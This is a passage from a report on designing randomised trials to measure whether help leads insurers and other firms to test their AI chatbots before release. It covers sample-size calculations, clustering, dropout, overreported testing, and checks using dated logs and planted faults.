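Managers' stated intentions are easier to change than their firms' behaviour. Five of the 17 randomised trials that Phipps and Fuller reviewed had positive results, on early outcomes such as an intention to adopt. The World Bank's *My practical tips for designing and analyzing powerful experiments* recommends measuring outcomes close to the intervention, because a trial is more likely to detect a change in them. For safety testing, that advice favours measuring the lower steps of the scale of uptake, which protect nobody. A reasonable compromise is to ask whether, before its latest release went live, the firm tested it against a written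 limit that could have stopped it. This is close to the fifth step but doesn't require a bad version to turn up during the trial.

The organiser draws lots to decide which of the participating firms get help, ideally within groups of firms similar in size and experience so that the two halves start out alike. If firms dislike the chance of getting nothing, they can all receive help in waves, in an order drawn by lot. Firms seem willing to wait. In one of the British projects, a coaching course, 17 of the 22 firms in the comparison group agreed to pay the fee up front although their turn was months away.

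The second group of firms has to wait for help until after the final measurement. If the help takes three months and the organiser wants to measure a year after it ends, the second group can't start before month 15. The British course taught its second group too soon to allow a long-term comparison. Measuring only the helped firms, before and after, would not be an adequate substitute. Bias testing at American hospitals rose by 13 percentage points in a single year, and in a before-and-after study that rise would have looked like an effect of whatever programme was running.

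Insurers can learn from one another because they share software suppliers, consultants and conferences. If the helped firms pass on their test cases, the comparison firms improve too and the trial underestimates the effect of the help. To reduce this problem, the organiser can assign whole groups of firms, such as all the customers of one claims-software supplier, to receive help or serve as the comparison. *A tailored intervention to implement guideline recommendations for elderly patients with depression* did this with family doctors, treating each of 80 Norwegian municipalities as a group. Subsidiaries of one company should always be in the same group.

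The Indian mills dropped many practices when managers left, so a test run in the month after training is weak evidence that firms will still use a tool a year later. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends measuring noisy outcomes such as profits several times to average out the noise. Whether a firm tests before release probably varies less than profits do, so repeated measurement would add less precision, but it would show when firms stop testing.

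Insurance regulators could run such a trial more easily than most. In March 2026, regulators in 12 American states began piloting a standard set of questions about insurers' AI (Coverager, *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*, 2026). They use the questions in several kinds of examination and in general inquiries, and their national association, the NAIC, plans to collect feedback from the companies (NAIC, June 2026). That feedback can show whether the questions are clear. To learn whether the questions lead insurers to test their AI more, the regulators could randomly choose which insurers to examine first and compare how much they test with how much the insurers still waiting do.

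### How many firms a trial needs

The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. Significance of 5% means that useless help would appear to make a difference in only one trial in 20. Power of 80% means that help which really works as well as hoped would show up in four trials out of five. For two equal groups, the number of firms in each is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

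Here p₁ is the share of firms that would test before release without help, p₂ is the share with help, and p̄ is the average of the two. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power.

A starting share of 20% is a reasonable guess. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a survey of product managers, 25% reported auditing generative AI tools and 14% reported adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults). These figures come from individuals describing their own practices, so the true share of firms could be quite different.

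| Share that tests before release | Firms in each group | Firms in all | Cost of helping one group at $10,500 a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 20% to 40% | 82 | 164 | $0.9 million |
| Rises from 20% to 30% | 294 | 588 | $3.1 million |
| Rises from 20% to 27% | 575 | 1,150 | $6.0 million |
| Rises from 20% to 25% | 1,094 | 2,188 | $11.5 million |

The price is based on group advice in Colombia, and help with testing a chatbot may well cost less. Halving the expected gain more than triples the number of firms needed. The last two rows are the worrying ones, because the health care review would imply 27% for tailoring, and gains of five points are common for such programmes. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for digital health implementation in chronic disease care* reports differences of about three to five percentage points for the more successful kinds of strategy.

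Even 82 firms in each group is optimistic, since it assumes that every firm accepts the help and reports back. A fair comparison includes all the firms randomly assigned to get help and all those assigned to wait, because firms that drop out probably differ from those that stay. If half the firms assigned to get help don't accept it, a rise to 40% among those that do becomes a rise to 30% overall, and the trial needs 294 firms in each group.

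Trials also have to enrol extra firms because many don't answer the surveys. In 11 of the British trials, an average of 43% of participants answered. At that rate, the organiser would have to enrol 191 firms in each group to get answers from 82. A London trial that encouraged shops, restaurants and hotels to adopt AI aimed for 500 firms, recruited 229 and heard from 43 at the end, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *Lessons on designing tech RCTs with SMEs* (2022).

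Assigning firms in clusters increases the number of firms required, because firms in the same cluster tend to behave alike. With five firms per cluster and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number rises by 40%, from 82 to 115 per group.

Recruitment may therefore be the hardest part. Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimental Notes* (2022) describes an experiment in Singapore in which about 2% of more than 10,000 invited firms enrolled in a training programme. At that rate, an organiser would have to invite 8,200 firms to get 164. Firms with falling performance were 64% more likely to sign up than improving firms, so the volunteers were not typical. Few countries are likely to have 164 mid-sized insurers with claims assistants, so a national trial would probably have to include banks, retailers and other firms that deploy AI.

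### What a dozen firms can show

Many pilots have about a dozen firms. Suppose a trade association helps six and leaves six alone, and the help doubles the share that tests, from 20% to 40%. About a third of the time, the six firms left alone would do at least as well as the six it helped. The association would get a statistically significant result about once in 80 attempts. Even if four helped firms tested and none of the others did, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

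So a funder can't learn from a pilot of this size whether the help works, and a disappointing result is no reason to abandon it. The Indian study got results from 17 firms, but its consultants changed many practices at once over several months. Innovation Growth Lab recommends combining remedies when firms are scarce, even though nobody can then tell which one mattered. For firms with two limits, combining remedies is the right choice even when firms aren't scarce. An organiser could compare training plus a release gate with no intervention, using 164 firms, and test the two separately in a later trial only if the combination works.

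Small pilots are good for finding problems that would ruin a large trial. If one firm in four can't export its test logs, a pilot of 12 firms has a 97% chance of including at least one such firm. Phipps and Fuller think earlier piloting could have exposed the lack of interest that hurt several of the British trials.

### Real use and reported use

People overstate even what they do for their own health. In *Overreporting of adherence to hepatitis C direct-acting antiviral therapy*, patients reported taking 95% of their medicine on average, but an objective measure showed 76%. Managers who have just received free help with testing have at least as much reason to overstate how much testing they do.

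When firms exaggerate their testing, a survey can hide a real effect or show a false one. Suppose help raises the share of firms that test from 20% to 40%, but in both groups 30% of the firms that don't test say they do. The reported shares are then 44% and 58%, and the trial needs 199 firms in each group instead of 82 to detect the smaller difference. The problem is worse if the firms that received help exaggerate more than the others. Suppose the help has no effect, so 20% of firms test in both groups. If 40% of the non-testers who received help claim to test, compared with 20% of the other non-testers, the survey will show 52% against 36%, and the programme will wrongly appear to have worked.

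The London researchers checked firms' websites for chatbots. Outsiders can't see whether a firm runs tests, so an organiser has to ask for records and should make sharing them a condition of joining. Otherwise, comparison firms are less likely to respond, as the British trials found.

**Dated logs.** The organiser compares the firm's test logs with its release record. Suppose the insurer produces logs for 24 of its 26 releases, but 15 of them were created in the fortnight before the visit. It therefore tested at most nine releases on time. The organiser can also rerun a few cases on a version the firm has kept, to check whether the replies roughly match those in the log.

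A ticket for a blocked release shows that the firm acted on a test result, but the number of blocked releases is a poor way to compare firms. Engineers who expect a test may take more care, so a firm with good testing could block fewer releases than one that has just started testing.

**Planted faults** give every firm the same chance to act. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) uses the method on individuals, giving human resources and finance professionals documents with errors added on purpose. The insurer could repeat the retailer's exercise by deleting the section on storm damage from the assistant's policy text, with a senior manager ready to keep the bad version from customers. In the same month, it would submit a harmless change, such as a reworded greeting.

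The test includes a harmless change because a process that blocks everything would also catch the fault. A firm passes only if it stops the faulty change and releases the harmless one. A process that blocked half of all changes at random would pass a quarter of the time, or one time in 16 if the test used two pairs of changes. The organiser should plant the same changes in both groups of firms, on dates the staff don't know, and only after the logs have been collected, because an unexpected fault may prompt a comparison firm to start testing.
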